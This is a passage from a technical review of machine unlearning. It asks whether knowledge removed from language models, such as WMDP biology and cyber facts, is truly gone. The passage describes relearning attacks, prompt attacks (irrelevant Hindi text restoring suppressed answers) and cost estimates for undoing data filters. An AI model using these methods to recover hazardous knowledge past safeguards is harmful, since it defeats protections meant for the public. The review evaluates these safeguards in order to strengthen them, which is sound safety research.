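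Researchers can also reduce the overlap in a model without changing the data. Pont and Garth separated unwanted concepts from task information in existing representations before applying standard erasers. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by about 22 percentage points on average, while leaving a similar amount of the unwanted concept. The damage from erasure therefore depends partly on how a representation arranges two concepts, not just on how often they occur together. By contrast, $\beta$ for tubes and collapsed lungs is the same whichever network processes the X-rays.

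Neither $\beta$ nor $\kappa$ measures whether a model's concepts match human ones. Tubes and collapsed lungs are both ordinary medical categories, and a high $\kappa$ may just mean that the model counts labradors as dogs. If erasing horses from several models, using different methods, removed donkeys but left foals, that would be evidence of a mismatch.

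## How does knowledge come back after unlearning?

Like image generators, language models can regain what unlearning removed. This usually happens when someone trains the model a little further, which researchers call relearning, or rewords the question. Neither result necessarily shows that the knowledge stayed in the weights, because the model may have learned the answers from the new training text or reconstructed them.

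### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it completely, a model from a world where the answer was 1949 would end up with the same weights, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols,

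$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if knowing one quantity gives no help in guessing the other.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a collection of facts, split it into two groups, $T$ and $V$, then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. This works only if the two groups are independent. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anybody work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so if training on the first fact brings back the second, the second was probably still in the model. The original WMDP contains near-duplicate questions, and training on one of a pair would teach the model the other, so Deeb and Roger filtered it, keeping 785 of the 3,260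 biology and cybersecurity questions.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget texts and better at predicting the retain texts. Besides the filtered WMDP, they used the dates of twentieth-century events and questions from MMLU. In each case they retrained on four groups of 157 questions and tested on a fifth. Their measure, the recovery rate, is

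$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

When Deeb and Roger limited unlearning to a 5% loss of accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when they pushed RMU so far that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

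A model can reconstruct an unlearned fact from other facts it retains, even when $T$ and $V$ are independent. For example, it can work out when Juan Carlos took the throne from the date of Franco's death. Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset prevents this by using random birth years for made-up people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then tried to unlearn. After the same retraining, the model unlearned with RMU recovered most of the birth years, while a model that had never been trained on them scored at most 31.2%. The unlearned model could not have inferred random birth years from other facts, so RMU must have left them in the weights.

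The other two methods did much better on the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are more superficial than facts from the main training, and so easier to remove. If they are right, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look more reliable than it is. The result is also sensitive to the dataset, since retraining did recover the information when an early version accidentally gave some people two different birthdays.

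Low recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for collections of separate facts, because a skill such as programming can't be split into independent halves.

### Related text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained models on text related to the removed knowledge but without the answers. In one experiment, they used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They unlearned the authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model, then retrained it on some of the same material with certain book titles missing. In another, they retrained a version of Llama 2 on passages from Harry Potter after deleting every sentence with the word "Hermione" or "Granger". Both models then produced names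 that weren't in the retraining text. The retraining succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. Too much retraining also lowered the success rate, because the model began to invent titles resembling those it had just read.

To check that the missing titles couldn't be inferred from the text, Hu and colleagues took a model that had never learned about the authors and trained it on the same text. It got 0% of the titles right both before and after this training. An invented title is also nearly impossible to infer, so this design separates stored knowledge from new inference about as well as the birthdays do.

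Their experiment on hazardous knowledge is less conclusive. They retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on general articles about the subjects of WMDP questions, after filtering out anything that answered the questions. They then asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Three gradient-based methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. But they didn't run the control with an uninformed model here, and general biology could help a model reason its way to an answer, which it couldn't do for a made-up title. The ratings also reward relevance. In one case the relearned model wrote a general essay about smart home security, and GPT-4 rated it 6, compared with 7 for the original model's more direct reply.

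Hu and colleagues also built a small example to show why retraining on related text can bring knowledge back. They trained Llama 2 to memorise strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They unlearned the strings, then retrained the model on text that always stopped at "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if it had recurred seven times, in 23% of tests if it had recurred three times, and never if it had appeared only once. Their explanation is that gradient-based unlearning makes each word less likely given the words before it but doesn't break the association between the words, so the model produces "Mark" once "Anthony" becomes likely again. Some recovery may therefore need only a strong association between two items, rather than a concept.

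### Changing the question

If a new prompt recovers an answer, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model than recovering it through relearning, because prompting doesn't change the weights. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because it tests only one way of reaching it.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested models unlearned with eight methods on altered biology questions from WMDP. They translated the questions, turned them into conversations or poems, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front. One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised accuracy to 57.3%, which restored more than three quarters of the original model's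 margin over guessing. The Hindi text contained no biology and the model only had to pick a letter, so it had little opportunity to infer the answers anew. Jang and colleagues don't know why this worked, but they suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression that ELM taught it.

No prompt had a comparable effect on the other methods. RMU and two others withstood the prompts and left the models' general ability roughly unchanged. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) and three more also withstood them, but the models lost some general ability, which may explain part of the apparent robustness.

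Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust removal, but this holds only for the prompts they tried. Deeb and Roger retrained the WMDP creators' RMU version of Zephyr-7B and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so most of the knowledge that the prompts failed to reach was evidently still in the model.

RMU's low scores also partly reflect invalid answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues counted the remaining 60% as guesses with 25% accuracy, for a total of $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 25 = 31\%$. ELM's total was similar, but 90% of its replies were valid and most of those were wrong.

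Unlearning a fact expressed in one form often leaves the model able to use it in another, a problem researchers call form-dependent bias. Hu and colleagues found that common methods failed to remove WMDP knowledge from the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. They suspect the methods failed because the forget set consisted of academic articles, while that model had learned to answer questions. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference worked best when the unlearning text was in the same multiple-choice form as the test.

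A model can also recognise an answer that it fails to produce. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed concepts such as Harry Potter and World War II, then asked the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, answered 7.3% of the open questions correctly and 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones. Guessing explains only part of the difference. If the model knew a share $s$ of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, then $s + (1-s)/4 = 0.434$, so $s$ is about 25%, more than three times the score on open questions.

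After relearning, a model can recover on multiple-choice questions but not on open ones. When Hu and colleagues retrained an RMU model, its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%. Its score on open questions rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of its replies repeated a single token. Someone who tested it only with multiple-choice questions would conclude that the knowledge was back, even though the model was still useless for answering open questions. A model that had lost a concept should fail every kind of test of it, so when it fails only some kinds, the unlearning method has probably interfered with particular ways of using the concept.

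### A shared inhibitor

Retraining on one set of facts could restore unrelated facts if a single mechanism was suppressing all of them. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning adds a context-dependent inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses knowledge only when the input resembles the forget set. A simplified version shows why this would make relearning so easy. Let the model's preference for the correct answer to question $i$ be

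$$z_i = k_i - b\,g_i$$

Here $k_i$ is how strongly the network stores the fact, $b$ is the strength of the inhibitor, and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is how closely the question resembles the forget set. If unlearning works by raising $b$, it leaves every $k_i$ unchanged.

Now retrain on $n$ of the facts to reduce a loss $L = \sum_i \ell(z_i)$. The slopes that gradient descent follows are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'(z_i)\,g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = \ell'(z_i)$$

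Retraining on each question pushes on that question's stored fact and on the inhibitor, so the pushes on the inhibitor add up across all $n$ questions. If the facts are about equally suppressed and $g_i$ is close to 1, the push on $b$ is $n$ times as large as the push on any $k_i$. With 628 training questions, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining would mostly weaken the inhibitor, which would also bring back facts that the training questions didn't cover.

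Qian and colleagues tested the idea by trying to create several inhibitors. Their method, layered unlearning, splits the forget set into groups $A$, $B$ and $C$. It unlearns $A$ while retaining $B$ and $C$, then unlearns $A$ and $B$ while retaining $C$, and finally unlearns all three. If each stage adds an inhibitor, all three inhibitors suppress $A$ and only the last suppresses $C$. Retraining on $C$ should then remove the last inhibitor and leave $A$ suppressed, while retraining on $A$ should remove all three.

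They first tried two groups in a toy problem, where a simple classifier sorted points on a plane. Retraining on $B$ brought accuracy on $A$ back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Layering did not protect $B$ against retraining on $A$, as the idea predicts. They then divided WMDP questions at random into three groups and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent after retraining on multiple-choice questions.

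| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 |

Layering helped in the three cases where it should have and in none of the others, apart from a single point. But the protection was fragile. When Qian and colleagues retrained on ordinary text about group $C$ instead of questions, accuracy reached 36% on $A$ and 42% on $B$, so layering had hidden that knowledge more thoroughly without removing it.

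With SimNPO, a gradient-based method, layering gave some protection in both directions. Qian and colleagues allow for this, since the second stage might create an inhibitor for $B$ alone rather than for $A$ and $B$ together. But a hypothesis that fits both patterns is harder to refute. They infer the inhibitors in Zephyr-7B from the pattern of recovery, which something else could also produce.

Jang and colleagues trained probes to pick out the correct answer from the model's internal activations at each layer. For the ELM model, the Hindi text raised both the probes' accuracy and the model's own. This is consistent with an inhibitor that acts inside the network, before the model chooses a reply, and that the unusual prompt doesn't trigger.

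For the RMU model, the probes found almost nothing with or without the Hindi text. Deeb and Roger point out that this can't show the facts were removed, because a probe reads activations and the facts may still be in the weights. RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, so later layers may never receive the input they need to retrieve the facts they store. Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they reset the layer that RMU had damaged and then retrained the model, its score on open questions rose to 4.84, compared with 2.24 after retraining alone. The damaged layer seems to have been blocking much of what the rest of the network could still do.

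### Newer methods under the same tests

Suslik and colleagues think that much of the problem lies in a part of the network that earlier methods leave alone. Before the first layer, a language model replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with its embedding, which already contains some knowledge. The embeddings of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", for instance, should have features in common. The researchers' method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share, picks out those belonging to the unwanted concept, and subtracts them:

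$$e_t \;\leftarrow\; e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of features for the concept, $z_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of feature $i$ the token contains, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. Developers can combine this edit with a method that changes the later layers.

Suslik and colleagues removed 18 concepts from models, then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about each one. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy after relearning was 70% to 76% with earlier methods. With their full method, it rose from 29.1% to only 35%, where guessing gives 25%. This is one of the strongest results for persistent erasure, or erasure that permanently changes the weights. But the model also lost some accuracy on similar subjects, scoring 76.4% on multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 90.6% after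 a control edit that only added noise to the same embeddings.

It's less clear that the knowledge is gone. The edit changes the embeddings of the words people use to ask about the concept, so the model may fail to recognise "Hogwarts" while its later layers still store facts about the school. Questions that describe the school without using any of the edited words would help test this. A model with damaged embeddings might also be slow to learn anything about Harry Potter, including facts it had never learned before.

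The same doubt applies to methods designed to resist retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 26%, and that fine-tuning on 60 samples raised it to 63%. With the paper's additional training, the same 60 samples raised it only to 36%. The samples came from the forget set itself, so the experiment measures how slowly the model relearns, not whether the old knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger warn that a method can pass such a test by making fine-tuning harder. They tested one such method, RepNoise, and found that with a wider range of training settings the model did as well as the original after fine-tuning.

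*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others. It also compares models that start with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material, since otherwise a small rise might only mean that less knowledge was removed in the first place. Adding the paper's method, MCU, to an existing unlearning method reduced how much knowledge came back on both datasets. This is better evidence of progress than slow relearning, but it does not show that the knowledge was completely removed.

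Other methods still do badly against relearning. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scores almost perfectly on TOFU, but fine-tuning the model on the forget set worsens its results and those of its closest rival. That fine-tuning teaches the model the facts it was meant to lose, so a model with no trace of them would also get better at answering questions about them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) presents variants of RMU, one of which lowers Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, close to chance. The paper acknowledges that these variants may not erase the knowledge and that relearning can bring it back.

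### Does the model suppress a category as a unit?

When retraining on some facts restores independent ones from the same category, something must have been suppressing them together. The suppression may have followed a boundary in the network that lies near the human category. That would count in favour of shared concepts, even though the removal failed, but it is only inferred from the pattern of recovery. A simpler explanation is that unlearning may have introduced a general inhibition unrelated to the category, which fine-tuning then undoes.

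The unlearned models still answered questions on other subjects, so unlearning probably doesn't suppress everything a model knows. Whatever suppresses the forgotten facts must depend on the input. Hu and colleagues also found that the choice of retraining text matters. The table gives WMDP multiple-choice accuracy for a model unlearned with gradient ascent.

| Retraining text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
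| General text on related subjects, in English | 47.8 |
| The same kind of text in German | 43.8 |
| Gibberish | 25.1 |
| None | 24.7 |

Retraining on gibberish didn't help, so an arbitrary change to the weights isn't enough to bring the knowledge back. German text worked nearly as well as English, so what the retraining restores isn't tied to English wording, although the names of viruses and software are often the same in both languages.

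Gibberish is a weak control, however, because it's unlike anything a model normally reads. Coherent text about an unrelated subject would be better, and Jang and colleagues cite earlier work by Doshi and Stickland in which fine-tuning on unrelated material did reverse unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO tends to leave a model at a sharp minimum, where its loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly, so even a little further training can undo the unlearning. This could explain the reversal without assuming an inhibitor or a category.

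Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment is the most direct test of the inference. They sorted the questions into ten subject groups with little information in common, unlearned five and retained the other five. Then they retrained the model on four of the forgotten groups and tested it on the fifth. The model recovered the fifth group about as well as it recovered facts in the other datasets, where retraining and testing used the same kind of material. If unlearning had suppressed each subject separately, the fifth group should have stayed suppressed, because it shared little with the other four except that Deeb and Roger had unlearned them together.

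In another experiment, they made a model forget the birthdays of some invented people while keeping those of others. The two groups came from the same random generator, so no natural category separated them. To guarantee that the knowledge stayed in the model, they taught the birthdays using only the first half of the network, then unlearned using only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten people raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. Qian and colleagues also used arbitrary groups in their work on layered unlearning. They drew three groups of WMDP questions at random and still got RMU to suppress them partly separately.

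So the facts that come back together seem to be the ones a developer unlearned together, whether or not they form a category. In the simplified formula, relearning shows which facts share the inhibitor $b$. A concept boundary, if the model has one, would show up in $g$, which determines what the inhibitor responds to. Training shapes $g$ by contrasting the forget set with the retain set. When the forget set is about biology or hacking and the retain set is general web text, the network can tell them apart by subject, or even by vocabulary, without any concept of danger. The loss of ordinary virology knowledge in the original WMDP experiment fits this. So does a side effect described in the survey, in which words from the forget set make the model's answers to harmless questions worse.

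The category may still affect recovery. In Qian and colleagues' toy problem, recovery spread less between groups of points in separate regions than between groups that were mixed together. If language models behave similarly, facts from one subject should help to restore each other more than facts from different subjects. Researchers could test this by unlearning virology and cryptography together, retraining on half of the virology, and comparing how much of the remaining virology and of the cryptography comes back. Equal recovery would favour a general inhibition. Seeing the rest of the virology come back first would be much better evidence that the network treats virology as a unit.

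## Does a model that never learned the material recover it as easily?

To test whether knowledge that returns after unlearning was still in the weights, researchers give the unlearned model and a reference model the same further training and compare the results. The reference model never learned the material, so it can only learn it from the further training.

Write $A(M, D)$ for the model that results from fine-tuning $M$ on data $D$. The comparison is then

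$$\Delta = \mathrm{acc}\big(A(M_{\text{unlearned}}, D)\big) - \mathrm{acc}\big(A(M_{\text{reference}}, D)\big)$$

where acc is accuracy on removed material that isn't in $D$. Complete removal should give a $\Delta$ of about zero, and a positive value points to leftover knowledge. A negative value means that the unlearned model has become worse at learning the subject than a model that never saw it. That may be useful to a developer, but it is a form of damage, not a more thorough removal.

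### Photographs that a model has to memorise

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* using image classifiers, which are small enough to train a second time. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and tried to remove the influence of 500 of its 5,000 airplanes. Strictly speaking, this is untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, not of the concept they illustrate. The model should still recognize airplanes because it was also trained on the other 4,500.

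The result depends heavily on which 500 airplanes the researchers choose. If they choose typical ones, the reference model recognises nearly all of them without having seen them, because they look like the rest. The same happens if they choose at random, since most airplanes in the set are typical. Without a reference model, a researcher could easily see an unlearned model recognise these airplanes and conclude that unlearning had removed nothing. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical airplanes, which a model is likely to get wrong unless it has trained on them.

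The reference model recognised slightly under half of these, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both on the retain set alone. The reference model did not improve, but some of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. This happened with Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations on forget examples away from the original ones, with SCRUB, which makes the model's predictions on them diverge from the original predictions, and with random relabelling. $\Delta$ was therefore about 50 percentage points. The unlearned models can't have learned the answers from the retain pictures, because the reference model was fine-tuned on the same pictures and gained nothing from them.

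The reference model is just as useful for comparison when the new training data includes some of the forgotten pictures. After fine-tuning on data that included up to 100 of the atypical airplanes, the reference model did somewhat better on the remaining ones, so part of the unlearned models' improvement was ordinary learning. When the forget set instead contained 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, the extra examples didn't help the reference model, since learning one atypical picture helps little with classifying another. Models unlearned with the vulnerable methods still returned to nearly 100% accuracy.

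### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the unlearned models recovered so easily because their weights had barely changed. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, $\|\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{unlearned}}\|_2$, and found that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. Circuit Breakers, SCRUB and random relabelling moved the weights very little.

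They also mixed the original model's weights in varying proportions with those of either the reference model or the SCRUB model, and tested the mixtures. Accuracy collapsed at intermediate proportions with the reference model but not with the SCRUB model, which suggests that unlearning had left the model in the same region of good solutions. Training on the retain pictures may pull it back to where it was. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they fine-tuned on test pictures that the original model had never trained on, which supports this explanation.

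They then designed methods to move the weights further. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. A third method, which trains the halfway mixture to perform badly, gave less protection. It created a barrier between the models without moving the weights far, so distance seems to predict resistance to relearning better than a barrier does.

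But removal can't just be a matter of distance, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Weight Distortion also never uses the forget set. It damages everything the network has learned and repairs only what is needed for the retain set. Its success is a reason to think the old pictures are gone, but it doesn't show that the network stored them in a separable form.

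### Two students with the same answers

The airplane experiment tests memory for individual pictures. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked a similar question about whole abilities. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the ability to remove. They trained a reference model of the same design on only the English. (They call this model the oracle and use "reference model" for the one trained on both languages.) A second version of the experiment aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

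The main experiment uses distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Here the teacher was the reference model, and it had two students. One started from the weights of the original model, which knew Korean, and the other from random weights. Training minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

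Here $p(w)$ is the probability the teacher gives to $w$ as the next token, and $q(w)$ is the probability the student gives it. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every token. Both students copied the teacher on English and Korean text until the divergence was close to zero, so all three models made almost the same predictions, including poor ones on Korean.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most Korean ability. The student with the original weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the reference model. The arithmetic experiment gave the same pattern.

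This result is stronger than the failure of any particular unlearning method. Many methods try to make a model's outputs match those of a reference model. The first student's outputs matched almost perfectly, but it still kept something that made Korean easy to relearn. Tests that only examine a model's answers would not have detected what it kept.

In practice nobody has a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. They suppressed the unwanted ability with one of three methods, including RMU, then trained a student from random weights to copy the resulting model. The student relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as the reference model. Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse. In the arithmetic experiments, it helped less after RMU, which left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition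 and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, than after a method called MaxEnt, which left it with 80% and 1.3%.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up. Damaging the weights more made the model harder to retrain, but repairing it took more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The idea is close to Weight Distortion, though the two papers arrived at it in different ways.

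UNDO did less well on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, the model became more resistant to relearning but lost almost five points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training used.

### Is cheap removal an incoherent goal?

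Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, has since argued more broadly that a network learns whatever weights help with prediction, and that the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. In his view, what people regard as one capability results from that shared structure and is not a separate part that someone could take out. Removing it permanently would therefore mean rebuilding much of the network, and the work required would be proportional to how much has to change. If so, researchers looking for a method that is both efficient and robust may be pursuing an incoherent goal. He presents this as an intuition that his experiments support but do not prove.

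The reference model has the same architecture as the original and handles English without Korean, so a network of this kind can have one ability and lack the other. The student that started from random weights reached a similar state just by copying outputs. The difficulty was in reaching that state from weights that had already learned both languages. These findings count against reading that difficulty as evidence that models don't share human concepts.

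English and Korean are also very distinct human categories. They use different scripts, so almost anyone could sort the documents. If fast relearning happens even here, it isn't a reliable sign that a category lacks a natural boundary.

Lee could fairly reply that his claim is about the trained network, and that the reference model only shows how a different network might have turned out. The original might, for example, use the same weights to track the subject of a sentence in both languages, so that nobody could delete only the Korean part of that skill. The experiment doesn't test this, because relearning speed shows that something useful remained but not what it was. It could have been Korean vocabulary stored in separate weights, which the first round of distillation had only disconnected from the output.

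"Incoherent" also seems too strong for a goal that UNDO partly achieves. Removal that takes 60% as much compute as retraining uses a lot of compute, but its aim still makes sense. The amount needed might depend on how the developer trained the original model, since some training procedures try to confine a subject to chosen weights from the start.

### Filtering the training data

For larger models, the closest thing to a reference model is one trained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data without the documents they had identified as related to biological threats.

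The filter used key terms that a language model listed from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. It flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. The strong version discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. A weaker version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Neither version noticeably lowered the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

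A model can score far above chance on the public WMDP biology test without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a "cloze" test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models performed at chance on the cloze test.

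They then trained the models on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training, including those protected with Circuit Breakers. A milder test, fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text, is more relevant to leftover knowledge. The Circuit Breakers models quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models gained none. This matches the airplane result, but in a much larger model and a different medium. Hu and colleagues found that gibberish restores nothing, and this test shows that coherent text on other subjects can be enough. Since the filtered models trained on the same articles without improving, the articles can't have supplied the answers.

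Higher scores after relearning may not always mean that a model has recovered the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce the filter by training models on false documents about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biology in general and better at exploiting cues in the questions. The same effects may explain some of the "recovery" that studies report after relearning. Comparison with a reference model helps to reveal these gains because the reference model would improve too.

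A filtered model may also have learned some of the material that filtering was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in the English documents it was trained on. They therefore filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medicine while keeping the related subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

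The difference between these two figures suggests that a model learns a good deal of medicine from documents about other subjects. If such a model then relearns medicine quickly, it may be partly recovering what it learned from those documents. This makes it an imperfect control, and an unlearning method will look better than it is because $\Delta$ comes out too small.

### How much a clean model learns from a little text

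The filter in *Deep Ignorance* resists up to 10,000 steps of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing time for somebody who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of training is small in absolute terms, but they think the data may be harder to obtain than the computing time, since Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions.

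Maiwald and colleagues tested recovery in protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of amino acid sequences much as a language model fills in words. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. In the strictest version, they also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so little viral information could have remained in the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered models at predicting viral sequences but about as good at predicting others. After fine-tuning on the missing viral families, they matched the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 and used about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training.

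So a model that never learned a subject can catch up quickly, probably because it already has most of the knowledge it needs (here, how proteins work in general). Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence of leftover knowledge unless the experiment includes a control. The argument about redundancy also predicts quick recovery.

Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. In a test of how mutations affect proteins, the rank correlation between the largest filtered model's predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. Either knowledge of other proteins made up for the missing influenza proteins, or the unfiltered model had never learned much about them. At least for sequence prediction, filtering tended to do the most damage to the families that unfiltered models handled best,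 which favours the second explanation.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made models that were harder to retrain on medicine than models pretrained only on filtered data. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They compared this with filtering alone, with Rathi and Radford's token filtering, and with RMU applied to an already filtered model. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

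| | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary training by 20. Part of this increase may come from countering medical knowledge that slipped through the document filter, but token filtering also deals with that knowledge and only doubled the necessary training. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from making medicine harder to learn, which means a negative $\Delta$. A developer of an open model may want that but, as with RepNoise, slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

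RMU added very little when Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained without most of the medical text. This result doesn't show how much knowledge RMU leaves in an ordinary model.

The figures for document filtering are suspiciously low, because a hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The model probably learned the style of PubMed papers, which lowers its prediction loss on all of them. The unfiltered model's loss was an easy target to reach because that model didn't get the same extra training. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the original model as well, which would also help here. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed models still did worse than the document-filtered ones, but as well as the token-filtered ones.

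Glarou and Jaggi found another case in which a model's loss before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how hard it was to retrain. Training software keeps running averages of recent adjustments, which learning and suppression can either share or keep separate. In the smallest model, sharing them made the increase in loss on PubMed before any fine-tuning more than 20 times as large. Nearly all of that increase disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was no harder to retrain than with separate averages. It had also become far worse at biology, which Glarou and Jaggi wanted it to retain.

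### A concept rebuilt in the prompt

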